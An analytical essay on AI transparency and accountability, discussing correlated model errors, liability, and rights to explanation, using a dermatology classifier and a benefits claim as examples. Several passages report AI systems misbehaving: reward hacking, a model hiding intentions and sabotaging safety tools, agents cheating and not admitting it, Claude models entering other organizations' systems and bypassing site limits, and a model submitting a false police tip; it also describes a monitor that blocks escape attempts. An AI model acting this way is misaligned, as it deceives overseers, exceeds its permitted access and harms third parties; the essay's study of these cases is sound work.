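Different AI systems often make the same mistakes on questions that test knowledge. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore come to share more of their remaining mistakes.

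Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. Correlations between human forecasters typically range from 0.1 to 0.3.

These results complicate Hill's contrast between uniform humans and diverse AI. He could reply that he meant uniform processes and goals, and that two systems can miss the same exam question but behave very differently as agents. Even so, uniformity isn't always an advantage, because decision-makers that are more alike can predict each other more easily but are less useful as second opinions on each other's decisions.

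### Three readers and three copies

Suppose three doctors read the same scan, each is wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. They decide by majority, so the decision is wrong only if at least two of them are. The probability of this is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7%. Now replace the doctors with three copies of a classifier that is also wrong 5% of the time. The copies are wrong about the same scans, so the majority is wrong 5% of the time. Among 10,000 patients, the doctors would make about 73 wrong decisions and the copies 500, even though each doctor is exactly as accurate as each copy.

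Real doctors are not fully independent, because they have had similar training and find the same scans difficult. In a simple model of this, all three readers share a single verdict in a fraction *r* of cases and judge independently in the rest. The correlation between any two readers' errors is then *r*, and the majority is wrong with probability

*r* × 0.05 + (1 − *r*) × 0.00725

| Correlation between two readers' errors | How often the majority is wrong |
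|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 1.6% |
| 0.6 | 3.3% |
| 1 (identical copies) | 5.0% |

Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between human groups and the models. For human forecasters, a correlation of 0.2 is in the typical range. A hospital that buys a second opinion from another company's model may therefore benefit less than it expects.

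Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a language model the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways, since machines don't mind the repetition. This would catch some errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports that the odds of an error were about eight times as high when a model's answers were inconsistent. But the models made 1,213 of the 2,014 errors (60%) consistently, so asking again wouldn't have exposed them.

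A human reader is a better check, but probably only if they haven't seen the AI's answer. When Shi and colleagues' raters worked alone, they were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. Raters who saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, were right on 20.6% of those items. The comparison doesn't prove that Sonnet's suggestions caused the difference. If they did, a hospital that showed doctors the AI's answer first would lose much of the benefit of having two different kinds of reader.

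### The argument from scale

Identical copies also let one system decide far more cases than any person could. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people's decisions also affect a whole country, such as those of a supreme court or an official who can send the armed forces to war. They argue that higher stakes call for more transparency from any decision-maker.

Being widely used doesn't by itself make a system worse. If a thousand dermatologists assess 100 moles each and misjudge 5% of them, they make 5,000 mistakes, as many as a classifier with the same error rate would make on 100,000 moles. But the dermatologists' mistakes are likely to be more varied, while the classifier may fail repeatedly on one kind of mole. A patient with such a mole would get the same wrong answer at a second hospital that used the same classifier.

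Kim and colleagues simulated this problem in hiring. Twenty firms with the same vacancy each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case careful human recruiters would have rejected them everywhere too. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that shared algorithms can benefit applicants on average, because those who receive offers have more firms to choose from. But an applicant whom the models wrongly reject has fewer other firms that might hire them.

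Using copies of one classifier also has an advantage. Once engineers find a kind of mole that it misjudges, they can correct every copy far faster than anyone could retrain a thousand dermatologists, although a faulty update can spread just as quickly.

Zerilli and colleagues can accept all this by counting shared errors as part of the stakes, but they would then have to apply the same rule to people. A supreme court's mistake binds every lower court, and a bad national guideline can mislead every doctor who follows it. On this view, a classifier that serves a whole country should face much more scrutiny than a single dermatologist, and about as much as a national guideline. This avoids a double standard while giving critics of opaque AI much of what they want in practice.

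### More explanation or more testing

Hill concludes that AI should meet a higher standard of transparency than people. If his argument succeeds, it shows that people should be more careful with AI, but they could do that by testing each new version, restricting what the system can do, or having a person check its decisions independently. Gray Swan ran two agents and discovered, without having to explain either, that one cheats nearly eighty times as often as the other.

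Testers have to think of what to test, though, and this limitation matters more for AI. They can guess where a doctor will go wrong because they share many of the doctor's weaknesses, but it may never occur to them to try the input that makes an unfamiliar system fail. Engineers who can see which features a classifier uses may find a problem that nobody would have thought to test for. It is also unsafe to wait for a failure if a system could do irreversible harm the first time it fails. Hill's case for transparency is much more convincing for such a system than for DERM.

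It is also a case for explanations that reveal the process behind a model's output. Hill warns that plausible reasons can disguise a dangerous process, so he can't be satisfied with the reason-giving explanations that Zerilli and colleagues recommend. AISI's tests support his warning. According to 茄子, models didn't always admit to cheating when researchers asked them, and their written reasoning didn't reveal every case either. AISI checks its published results by having people review what the models did.

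Explanations seem to help most with ordinary decisions. Mayne and colleagues found explanations useful for predicting models' answers, but those explanations mostly concerned short, standardized descriptions of patients, employees and the like. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies a similar test to unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended requests, and the models' explanations didn't improve predictions. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the new explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Hill is worried about strange behaviour, and on this evidence a model's own account of such behaviour is of little use.

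His objection therefore supports letting engineers and regulators examine an AI system's workings, in addition to testing it. It is a much weaker argument for giving each patient an explanation, because someone whose mole DERM has labelled benign can't tell from a list of reasons whether the label is one of DERM's stranger mistakes.

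## Accountability and the capacity to be sanctioned

If a dermatologist carelessly dismisses a melanoma, the patient can sue, a tribunal can strike the dermatologist off the medical register, and colleagues may stop sending them patients. Nobody can do any of this to DERM. Some critics conclude that AI must be more transparent than people to make up for the missing sanctions. If they are right, premise 3 is false, because exposure to sanctions is a relevant difference between the doctor and the machine.

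### What sanctions are for

Accountability means that someone must answer for a decision and can face sanctions for it. It deters carelessness and dishonesty, and provides victims with compensation and someone who must answer to them. Different parties can serve these purposes. When a hospital doctor in England injures a patient through negligence, the NHS normally pays the compensation, while the doctor answers to the patient and the General Medical Council.

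DERM can't do any of them. But a patient who needs money for treatment can get it from the hospital or from Skin Analytics, and an explanation of DERM's label wouldn't provide it. Having to explain itself wouldn't make DERM more careful either, since software doesn't fear exposure. So it isn't clear how more explanation could make up for the lack of sanctions.

Sanctions give people a reason to trust work they can't watch. A patient can't tell whether a dermatologist looked properly at a mole, but knows that carelessness could end the dermatologist's career. The patient has no such assurance about the AI system DERM, so someone has to check its work more directly. Explanations are one way to do that, though testing is another.

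### Temptation and training

Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need sanctions only because their motives can lead them astray. A dermatologist may want to get home, please a private client or hide an earlier mistake. A machine has no such motives, so it doesn't need the threat of sanctions. On this view, sanctions only bring people up to a standard that machines already meet.

This is convincing for DERM, which gains nothing by calling a mole benign. Its maker might gain from a version that refers fewer patients to dermatologists, but the law can punish a company. It is less convincing for AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the system's attempts and the system is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a model earns a point whenever its code passes a set of tests. It can earn the point by writing good code, or by writing code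 that detects the tests and returns the expected answers, which researchers call reward hacking. If the scoring program can't distinguish the two, training reinforces both.

The effects can spread beyond the original task. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic paper about an experimental model trained on real coding exercises from Claude's development. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so.

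Zerilli and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that nothing can give a machine an incentive to behave badly, at least if a reward in training counts as an incentive. They are still right that threatening it with disgrace would be pointless. Developers have a more powerful remedy, because they can change what training rewards. But they can only correct shortcuts they know about. A shortcut that the scoring program fails to detect earns full reward, just as an employee keeps the money from false expenses that nobody notices. The cheating that Gray Swan measured in AI agents suggests that developers still miss many shortcuts.

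Developers can also stop an action instead of deterring it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, none of which requires an explanation of why the model tried.

### The people behind the system

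The simplest reply to the critics is that the people who build and use an AI system can still face sanctions. A hospital that negligently discharges patients based on DERM's labels can be liable, and a regulator can take an unsafe device off the market. A doctor who makes the decision can be sanctioned, as can the hospital. If DERM makes it instead, the hospital and the manufacturer can still be sanctioned, but the threat of sanctions no longer applies to whoever examines the mole.

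Some philosophers doubt that a person can always be held responsible for harm an AI system causes. Suppose a self-driving lorry kills a pedestrian. Its engineers could not have foreseen what the neural network would do, its owner had no control over it, and blaming the lorry makes no sense. If people are morally responsible only for what they can control and foresee, nobody is responsible for the death. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

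Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little. In Kiener's view, someone is morally answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability" because it doesn't require the person to have done anything wrong.

The idea rests on an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver kills a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but he would wrong the parents if he shrugged and told them the death had nothing to do with him. They are entitled to hear what happened, what care he took, and that he takes their loss seriously.

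To explain why, Kiener borrows an argument from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If parents have good reason to take their children to the beach but fail to, they still have a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologizing. Similarly, a driver's obligation to protect pedestrians outlasts the accident, and answering to the victim's parents is part of the next best thing. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of our reaction to the driver, not as a proof. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the driver's judgment was sound.

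Kiener then applies the idea to a self-driving car. Carol wrote its software, which speeds the car up when the road looks clear but sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when someone else shares it. If Carol had only written a faulty backup system that never ran, she would not be answerable, since she would not have contributed to the crash.

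Real systems also have testers, interface designers, safety consultants and executives, all with obligations to prevent accidents. Victims can't realistically hold all of them to account, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

If Kiener is right, someone can still be answerable to the victims when an opaque AI causes harm. A person can answer for a harm without explaining in detail what went wrong. The driver, for example, can truthfully say that he did his best and failed. Skin Analytics could likewise answer for a missed melanoma by describing how it tested DERM and how many cancers it expected DERM to miss, even if nobody could explain why DERM labelled the lesion as it did.

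But such answers may satisfy people too easily. Zerilli and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which people tried to jump the queue for a photocopier. They succeeded more often if they added "because I have to make copies", although this gave no reason for letting them go first. People presumably expect a better explanation for a death. Even so, if twelve contributors to a fatal crash each told the victim's family that they had done their best, the family couldn't tell which of them had. Kiener accepts that blame may be appropriate if an inquiry finds someone at fault, but an opaque system makes such an inquiry harder.

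### The false tip in Philadelphia

A 2026 case shows how accountability for an AI system can work. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, one of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's tip form, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases.

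CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the police didn't notice the tip until Anthropic told them about it on 7 October, 81 days later. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to detectives.

Two days after contacting the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report describes four kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website, but does not name the affected organizations. It describes the real-world impact as "minimal". The police took it more seriously, and said in a statement that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

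Anthropic answered for the tip as a company. It notified the agencies whose websites its models had used, briefed the White House and said it was changing its training. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. Fortune mentions no fine, lawsuit or disciplined employee.

A person who sent the same tip could have faced prosecution, because Pennsylvania law makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. Nobody at Anthropic chose to send the tip, and a court can't convict a model, so there does seem to be a gap in accountability under criminal law.

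There is no such gap in answerability. On Kiener's view, those who designed the exercise, those who let it run on live websites and those who trained the model would all be answerable if they contributed to the tip and should have guarded against it. Anthropic came forward as a company, so the police didn't have to choose among them. Kiener suggests that volunteering in this way is one solution to the dilemma, since it isn't arbitrary to hold someone answerable if they have offered to be.

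This arrangement is weak because the police depended on the company to report itself. The police might never have learned where the tip came from if Anthropic had kept quiet. If the company took most of the 81 days to notice the tip, it needs better monitoring, whereas a delay in reporting it would call for a legal deadline.

Even a company that is looking for incidents can miss them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. The fourth happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

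No hospital could search everything its doctors had said and done at work. In that respect, it is easier to hold someone accountable for an AI system than for a person, provided that the company keeps the records and outsiders can require it to search them. The fourth case was discovered during preparations for an outside review, which is a good reason to have more such reviews.

### Liability with and without fault

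When an AI system does serious damage, victims will want compensation, and whether they need an explanation depends on the kind of liability. Under fault-based liability, they have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they only have to show that the defendant's activity caused the harm, even if the defendant was careful.

Opacity matters much less under strict liability than under a fault-based rule. Suppose an AI system injures 20 people a year, at a cost of £100,000 each, and extra tests costing £500,000 a year would prevent eight of the injuries. Under strict liability, the company pays £2 million a year in compensation without the tests and £1.2 million with them. The £800,000 saving exceeds the cost of the tests, so the company has a financial reason to run them, whether or not anyone can explain the system.

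Under a fault-based rule, a court could find that skipping the tests was careless, because the tests cost less than the harm they prevent. The eight people the tests would have protected could then claim £800,000 between them, so running the tests would again be cheaper for the company. But if the system is so opaque that only two of the eight can prove their case, the company owes £200,000, and skipping the tests is cheaper.

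Strict liability therefore achieves much of what critics want from explanations. It would require a company that sells a diagnostic system to compensate patients the system harms, even if the company wasn't careless, but not to explain the system's decisions. Courts hold doctors liable only when they are at fault. There is a good reason to treat the company more strictly if patients can't prove carelessness in a system they can't examine, while other doctors can testify about what a competent doctor would have done.

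Strict liability has drawbacks too. The maker of a diagnostic system would have to pay for the cancers the system missed but would receive nothing for catching those that doctors would have missed, so a good product might never reach patients. A company may also be unable to pay for the damage from a very large disaster. And victims still have to show that the system harmed them, which a rejected job applicant may be unable to do.

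American legislators are considering several liability rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That description seems to fit the Philadelphia tip, although the police would have had little damage to claim for. The liability it describes could be either strict or fault-based, and a company that had taken every reasonable precaution would have to pay only if it were strict.

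The Act isn't law. Its sponsors announced an outline on 19 November (Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and by 4 December it was a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. Even if Congress passes it, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, which normally means liability for fault. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports on the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

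The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents, and a debate about who is responsible when a system causes harm during testing, before it is sold.

### When accountability needs an explanation

The table shows what someone has to find out for each purpose of accountability.

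| Purpose | What someone has to find out | Whether they need to explain the system's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation under strict liability | That the system caused the harm | Usually not |
| Compensation or punishment for fault | What the builder or user should have done differently | Often |
| Preventing a repeat by restricting the system | What the system did | Usually not |
| Preventing a repeat by correcting the system | Why the system did it | Yes |

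Finding fault sometimes requires only an explanation of what people did. If a hospital used DERM on a kind of lesion that nobody had tested it on, a court could find the hospital careless without knowing how the network worked. It is harder to decide whether the manufacturer should have prevented a particular error, because that may depend on what in the network or its training caused the error and whether reasonable tests would have revealed it.

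The cybersecurity incidents show why correcting a system takes more than knowing what it did. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had left them online. If the models broke into real systems only because they believed they were in a simulation, the main remedy is to set up the tests properly. If they would have carried on after realizing that the systems were real, the models themselves need correcting. The break-ins might look the same in both cases, so investigators have to work out why they happened.

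Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", its term for Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. This helps explain some of the cases, such as when a model got round a limit on what it could download, but it explains the Philadelphia tip less well. Filling in a public form doesn't obviously involve working around anything, and the model had chosen the task itself. Cutting off web access prevents another such tip during an internal evaluation, but a customer's copy of the model might still have web access.

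The demand for explanation can also conflict with the demand for sanctions. A company that expects to pay for every incident it reports has less reason to search its millions of transcripts for more. Air accident investigations avoid this conflict because they don't assign blame. A similar arrangement for AI could require companies to keep transcripts, report incidents by a deadline and open their systems to investigators. Victims could claim compensation separately under strict liability. DERM's patients would then have someone accountable to them and a way to get compensation, even if nobody could explain each label.

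## Whether people affected by a decision are owed reasons

Compensation helps people who have suffered from a wrong decision, but an institution may also wrong someone by making the right decision without giving reasons. If so, even a perfectly accurate AI system would leave some people with a legitimate complaint. *AI Explainability Reconstructed* (2023) lists four functions of reason-giving in law: it improves decisions, respects people's autonomy, supports due process and strengthens authority. Perfect accuracy would remove the need to improve decisions, but it wouldn't obviously affect the other three functions.

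Defenders of AI reply that people have a right only to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Cox (2026) calls this the Better Decision Argument.

### Two correct decisions without reasons

Suppose Leila applies for a disability benefit and encloses a letter from her doctor. An AI system refuses her claim, and nobody at the benefits office can tell her why. Tom has a scan for a persistent cough. An AI system labels a shadow on his lung as cancer, and nobody at the hospital can tell him what in the scan led to the label. Both decisions are correct, since Leila doesn't meet the legal conditions for the benefit and Tom does have cancer.

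Once a biopsy confirms Tom's diagnosis, he has little need to know how the system recognized the tumour. Leila has no comparable way to check the office's refusal, which also depends on rules that other people made and could have made differently. Without reasons, she can't tell whether the office applied the rules properly, whether the doctor's letter made any difference, or whether she should apply again if her back gets worse.

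Leila might want the office to justify the refusal or to explain what caused it. A justification would show that the refusal is correct. For example, the benefit might be for people who can't walk 50 metres, and her doctor says she can walk 200. A causal explanation would identify what produced the refusal, which could be something else, such as her postcode.

Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which make a decision right, from motivating reasons, which move someone to make it. *Justifiability and AI*, by Savulescu, Babic and Cohen, applies this distinction to software that explains an opaque system's decisions afterwards. People use such software to find out what led the system to its decision, but the paper argues that the software supplies normative reasons at most.

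### Public reason

Leila may disagree with the rule about walking, but she can see why it counts as a reason. No one could expect her to accept a refusal based on the belief that her illness was a punishment from God. This difference reflects the political ideal of public reason, which *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2018) traces from Rousseau and Kant to modern philosophers such as John Rawls. Public reason requires laws and political institutions to be justifiable to everyone from some common point of view, however much people disagree about religion or morality. Otherwise, people who reject a controversial belief are subject to the will of those who hold it.

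In 2021 the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure used the idea of public reason to argue for a strict duty to explain automated decisions.

1. An organization whose decisions affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities must be able to justify them with reasons those people can accept as citizens.
2. It can't do this if nobody can explain how it reached the decisions.
3. Individual people often can't fully explain their decisions either, but human institutions make up for this by requiring reasons, hearing objections and reviewing decisions.
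4. Nothing comparable makes up for the opacity of an AI system.
5. The law should therefore require organizations that automate such decisions to show that they can explain and justify them.

Steps 3 and 4 are a reply to the double standard argument. Maclure thinks comparing a single mind with a neural network leaves out the institutions in which people reason together. If an official had refused Leila's claim, she could have asked one of the official's colleagues to review it, then appealed to a tribunal. The tribunal would hear her evidence and give its own reasons, so it would hardly matter that nobody could see into the official's mind.

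An institution's decisions can also have reasons that no individual in it states. If refusals at Leila's office doubled after managers set a monthly target, the target would help explain them, even if no official mentioned it. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* argues that reasons people find in this way can be as useful as reasons they are given. Comparing humans with AI only by the reasons each can state may therefore also be a double standard.

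Step 4 is the weakest part of Maclure's argument. A tribunal could review an AI system's refusal the way it reviews an official's, by reading the doctor's letter and deciding the claim afresh. Maclure accepts that institutional remedies exist for AI too, and considers them more trustworthy than technical ones in many cases. But if a tribunal can supply the reasons, the organization can meet its duty without an explainable network. A tribunal alone isn't enough, though, because Leila can't judge whether an appeal is worth the trouble without knowing something about the refusal.

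Published reasons can also hide a judge's doubt. Cox points out that judges sometimes don't know what they ought to do, and takes this as a reason to doubt that the need for explanation favours human judges. A judge torn between two principles might choose one and write a ruling that makes the choice look obvious. The losing side would have a justification it could challenge on appeal, but wouldn't know how close it came to winning.

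### Testing and review in place of explanation

In *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Da Silva replies to Maclure that medicine already has ways of justifying treatments nobody can fully explain, and that these would work for AI as well. Before a doctor can use a new tool, it may have to pass clinical trials, a research ethics board and a regulator's safety review. A public health service may then assess whether the tool is worth its price. Professional guidelines and the law of negligence limit how the doctor uses it. Each stage produces reasons for or against the tool, and people can challenge many of those reasons.

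Da Silva argues that Maclure's supporters face a dilemma. If public reason requires people to know how an AI system works, it sets a stricter standard than medicine has ever applied to lithium, which doctors prescribe without fully understanding how it works. If public reason requires only good reasons for letting doctors use the system, tests and reviews can provide them even if the system remains opaque.

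Patients can also consent to a treatment without knowing how it works. Da Silva thinks doctors should probably tell patients that an AI system is opaque, as they should with a new drug that nobody understands. He also imagines a system that has long performed well on many kinds of patient, but that an audit suggests relies on strange features. He would keep it in use while researchers investigated.

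This is a good answer for Tom, because his doctors can cite the trials and, better still, the biopsy. Da Silva limits his defence to medicine and is most confident about lower-risk systems. He also admits that some tools escape parts of the review process, and he wants to strengthen that process.

Leila would get much less from the same answer. Suppose her office decides 100,000 claims a year and is right 98% of the time, so it makes 2,000 mistakes. If it refuses 20,000 claims and half the mistakes are wrongful refusals, 1,000 of the people it refuses, or 5%, were entitled to the money. An official could truthfully tell Leila that the system had passed every test. That would justify using the system, but it wouldn't justify refusing her claim, and she still wouldn't know whether she was one of the 1,000.

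Medicine has decisions like Leila's too, such as when a hospital must choose who gets a scarce treatment. Da Silva applies a well-known standard to these choices. They must be public, rest on relevant reasons that the people affected can be expected to accept, and be open to appeal, and regulation must enforce these requirements. He thinks opaque AI can meet this standard. But a patient the system ranks last can't make much use of a right to appeal without knowing what counted against them.

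### The right to explanation

Jongepier and Keymolen note in *Explanation and agency* that researchers have paid much less attention to why algorithmic decisions should be explainable than to what explanations are and how to build them into AI. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) gives one of the fullest accounts of why they should be. One of its examples is a model that Washington, D.C. introduced to rate teachers, after deciding in 2009 to improve its schools. The city used the ratings to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complicated and its details were secret, and teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs.

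Vredenburgh treats rights as limits on what decision-makers may do, and sets three conditions for them. The limit must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat. It must protect that interest better than the alternatives would. And the burden it imposes must be small enough that nobody could reasonably reject the limit.

A right to explanation protects "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to look after their own interests when dealing with an institution. Leila needs to be able to tell the office that her pain varies from day to day. She needs to know the rules well enough to plan, for instance by asking her doctor for a more detailed letter next time. If the office misread the letter she already sent, she needs to be able to challenge the mistake.

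This interest is strongest in institutions where some people have authority over others who can't realistically leave. Leila can't take her claim to another government. Vredenburgh includes private institutions that control access to important goods, so a bank or large employer could owe explanations too. The decision-maker would have to explain which rules led to the decision and what justifies them. In Leila's case, that means telling her about the 50-metre limit and the reason for it.

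Tom's diagnosis fits this account less well, because he couldn't have avoided cancer by learning the hospital's rules. He might still use an explanation to decide whether to seek a second opinion. He would have a stronger claim to an explanation if the hospital used AI to decide how long he should wait for surgery, because the hospital would then be applying a rule to him.

*No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) argues that in most cases no such right exists. Karlan and Kugelberg reject, among other versions, a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision and a right based on public reason. Vredenburgh's second condition shows one way their conclusion could be true. If a second official automatically reviewed every refusal, the review might catch more mistakes than explanations would, since many people never appeal. Leila would then have a right to the review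 instead. But a review that simply confirmed the refusal wouldn't help her plan her next application.

### Explanations that increase the state's power

Being told what to change doesn't always give people more freedom. Suppose the office tells Leila that she would have qualified if she hadn't lived with her sister. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation in the case of CK's phone contract. Leila knows what to do but not why it matters, and she may move out if she needs the money badly enough.

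Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that such explanations help people get what they want but also give the state more power over them. Some American authorities use algorithms to estimate the risk that a child will be harmed at home. Pamuk imagines one that tells parents what they must change to get their child back, such as giving up alcohol, having mental health treatment or moving house. Few parents would feel able to refuse, even if the instructions made no sense to them. Whoever chooses which changes to mention also influences how people live.

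Pamuk acknowledges that human officials make similar demands. But parents can argue with a social worker, and a social worker's demands are more likely to make intuitive sense. When people follow an algorithm's advice, they also make its predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

Pamuk proposes a system-level justification, in which the government would explain to the public, in ordinary language and by politically agreed standards, how a system distributes benefits and burdens and who is responsible for it. Publishing the technical details instead wouldn't work, because most citizens couldn't understand them and would depend on experts from private companies.

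For example, in March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups, and revoke the visas of students who had shown such support. The press reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The government didn't show the students the evidence against them or explain how it used the AI. Publishing the phrases the system looks for would have let students avoid them, but it wouldn't have given the public a justification for treating those phrases as support for terrorism, or for searching students' accounts at all.

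A system-level justification would suit the hospital that diagnosed Tom. The hospital could publish how many cancers its AI system misses, which patients the system serves worst, and why it considers those results acceptable. If the benefits office published the same kind of justification, people could debate the 1,000 wrongful refusals politically. Leila could join that debate as a citizen, but she would still need to know about her own claim.

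### Duties of consideration

People can also be wronged before there is a decision to explain. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about. Some of these duties are epistemic, meaning they concern what the decision-maker knows or believes, and others are practical. Grant and colleagues hold that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties, and that this counts heavily against opaque systems.

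An official who refused Leila's claim without opening the doctor's letter would plausibly violate an epistemic duty, and one who read the letter but didn't care what happened to her would plausibly violate a practical duty. Even if the refusal was correct and the official wrote a convincing justification for it afterwards, Leila would have grounds for complaint in either case, because nobody had taken her claim seriously.

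It is harder to say what would count as considering her claim if an AI system decides it. The office could run the claim again without the doctor's letter. If the result changed, that would show that the letter had some effect, but the system might have responded to its length rather than its content. To check whether the system had used the letter properly, the office would need to know more about how the system works. Duties of consideration are therefore more closely tied to what caused the decision than public reason is, since a justification written later can't establish that anyone considered the claim at the time.

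For Tom, consideration matters most when he and his doctors choose a treatment. He might prefer a few good months at home to a longer time in and out of hospital. A system that recommended surgery to everyone with his kind of tumour could be right about the tumour without taking his preference into account.

### Justifiable decisions and transparent algorithms

In 2026 Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu argued that people who ask for transparent algorithms should ask for justifiable ones instead. They call an algorithm justifiable if it helps people understand why its decision is correct, whether or not they learn how it reached the decision.

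In their main example, Dave has cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few years, but with nausea and mouth ulcers that would stop him enjoying food. He comes from a community in which meals matter a great deal, and he would see little point in living without enjoying them. His doctor, Susan, knows his background but overlooks it and leans towards chemotherapy. An AI system recommends palliative care, which would relieve his symptoms without trying to shrink the tumour. Its recommendation depends partly on Dave's ethnic group, which is correlated with his preferences and his risk of side effects.

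If Dave learned only what caused the recommendation, he would hear about his ethnicity and might reject advice that suits him. With a justification, he would hear about the meals, and Susan would notice what she had missed. Muralidharan and Savulescu suggest adding a second AI system to write such justifications. The second system's argument might not match how the first reached its recommendation, but Dave and Susan could check it for themselves.

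They also discuss a case that seems to count against their view. Sam, a Black man with a credit score of 680, applies for a loan. An AI system recommends refusing it, and a second system justifies the refusal on the grounds that his score is below 720. But the first system typically rejects similar white applicants only if their scores are below 660. Sam has suffered discrimination, but a banker who sees one application at a time will find nothing wrong with the justification, because a careful bank might reasonably use either threshold.

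Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that the remedy is to compare the justifications for many decisions. An auditor who compared Sam's file with those of white applicants would find two different thresholds without needing to know how the network works. They add that transparent systems need audits as well, because reading one decision, or even the whole formula, isn't enough to tell whether it is fair.

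This is a strong reply, but it depends on someone carrying out the audit. Sam can't, because he has only his own file. If Leila's office justified each refusal by citing "insufficient evidence", an auditor would have little to compare. Discrimination against a group with only a few members would also be hard to detect. When there is no audit, or an audit is unlikely to reveal discrimination, the cause of a decision still matters to the person it affects, even if the justification is sound.

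A system designed to defend every recommendation will also defend the wrong ones. Muralidharan and Savulescu expect its arguments for mistakes to contain false claims or bad reasoning that an expert could spot, though they accept that people may sometimes be taken in. The choice blindness experiments, in which invented reasons sounded as convincing as real ones, suggest that this is a serious risk. The proposal also assumes that a person considers each recommendation and makes the final decision. If the benefits office sends out refusals that nobody has read, no human reasoning can make up for a flaw in the system's reasoning.

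### Explaining the decision instead of the AI

Even a person who reads each recommendation may not add much. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) cites an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Without help, they were right 55.5% of the time. With advice from an AI system that was right 86% of the time, they were right 53.9% of the time, largely because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with the system. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Those given a system that was 85% accurate did worse and put in less effort than those given one that was 75% accurate.

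Buijsman uses these results against people who think only accuracy matters. If they care about outcomes, they should care about the accuracy of the final decision, which can be poor even when the AI is good. Explanations might help people judge when to follow the AI's advice. Most current methods of explaining AI have made little difference in experiments, but a few designed for a particular task have reduced overreliance on it. Explanations also help institutions correct mistakes later, because people who accept the facts behind a decision can challenge the reasoning only if they know what it was.

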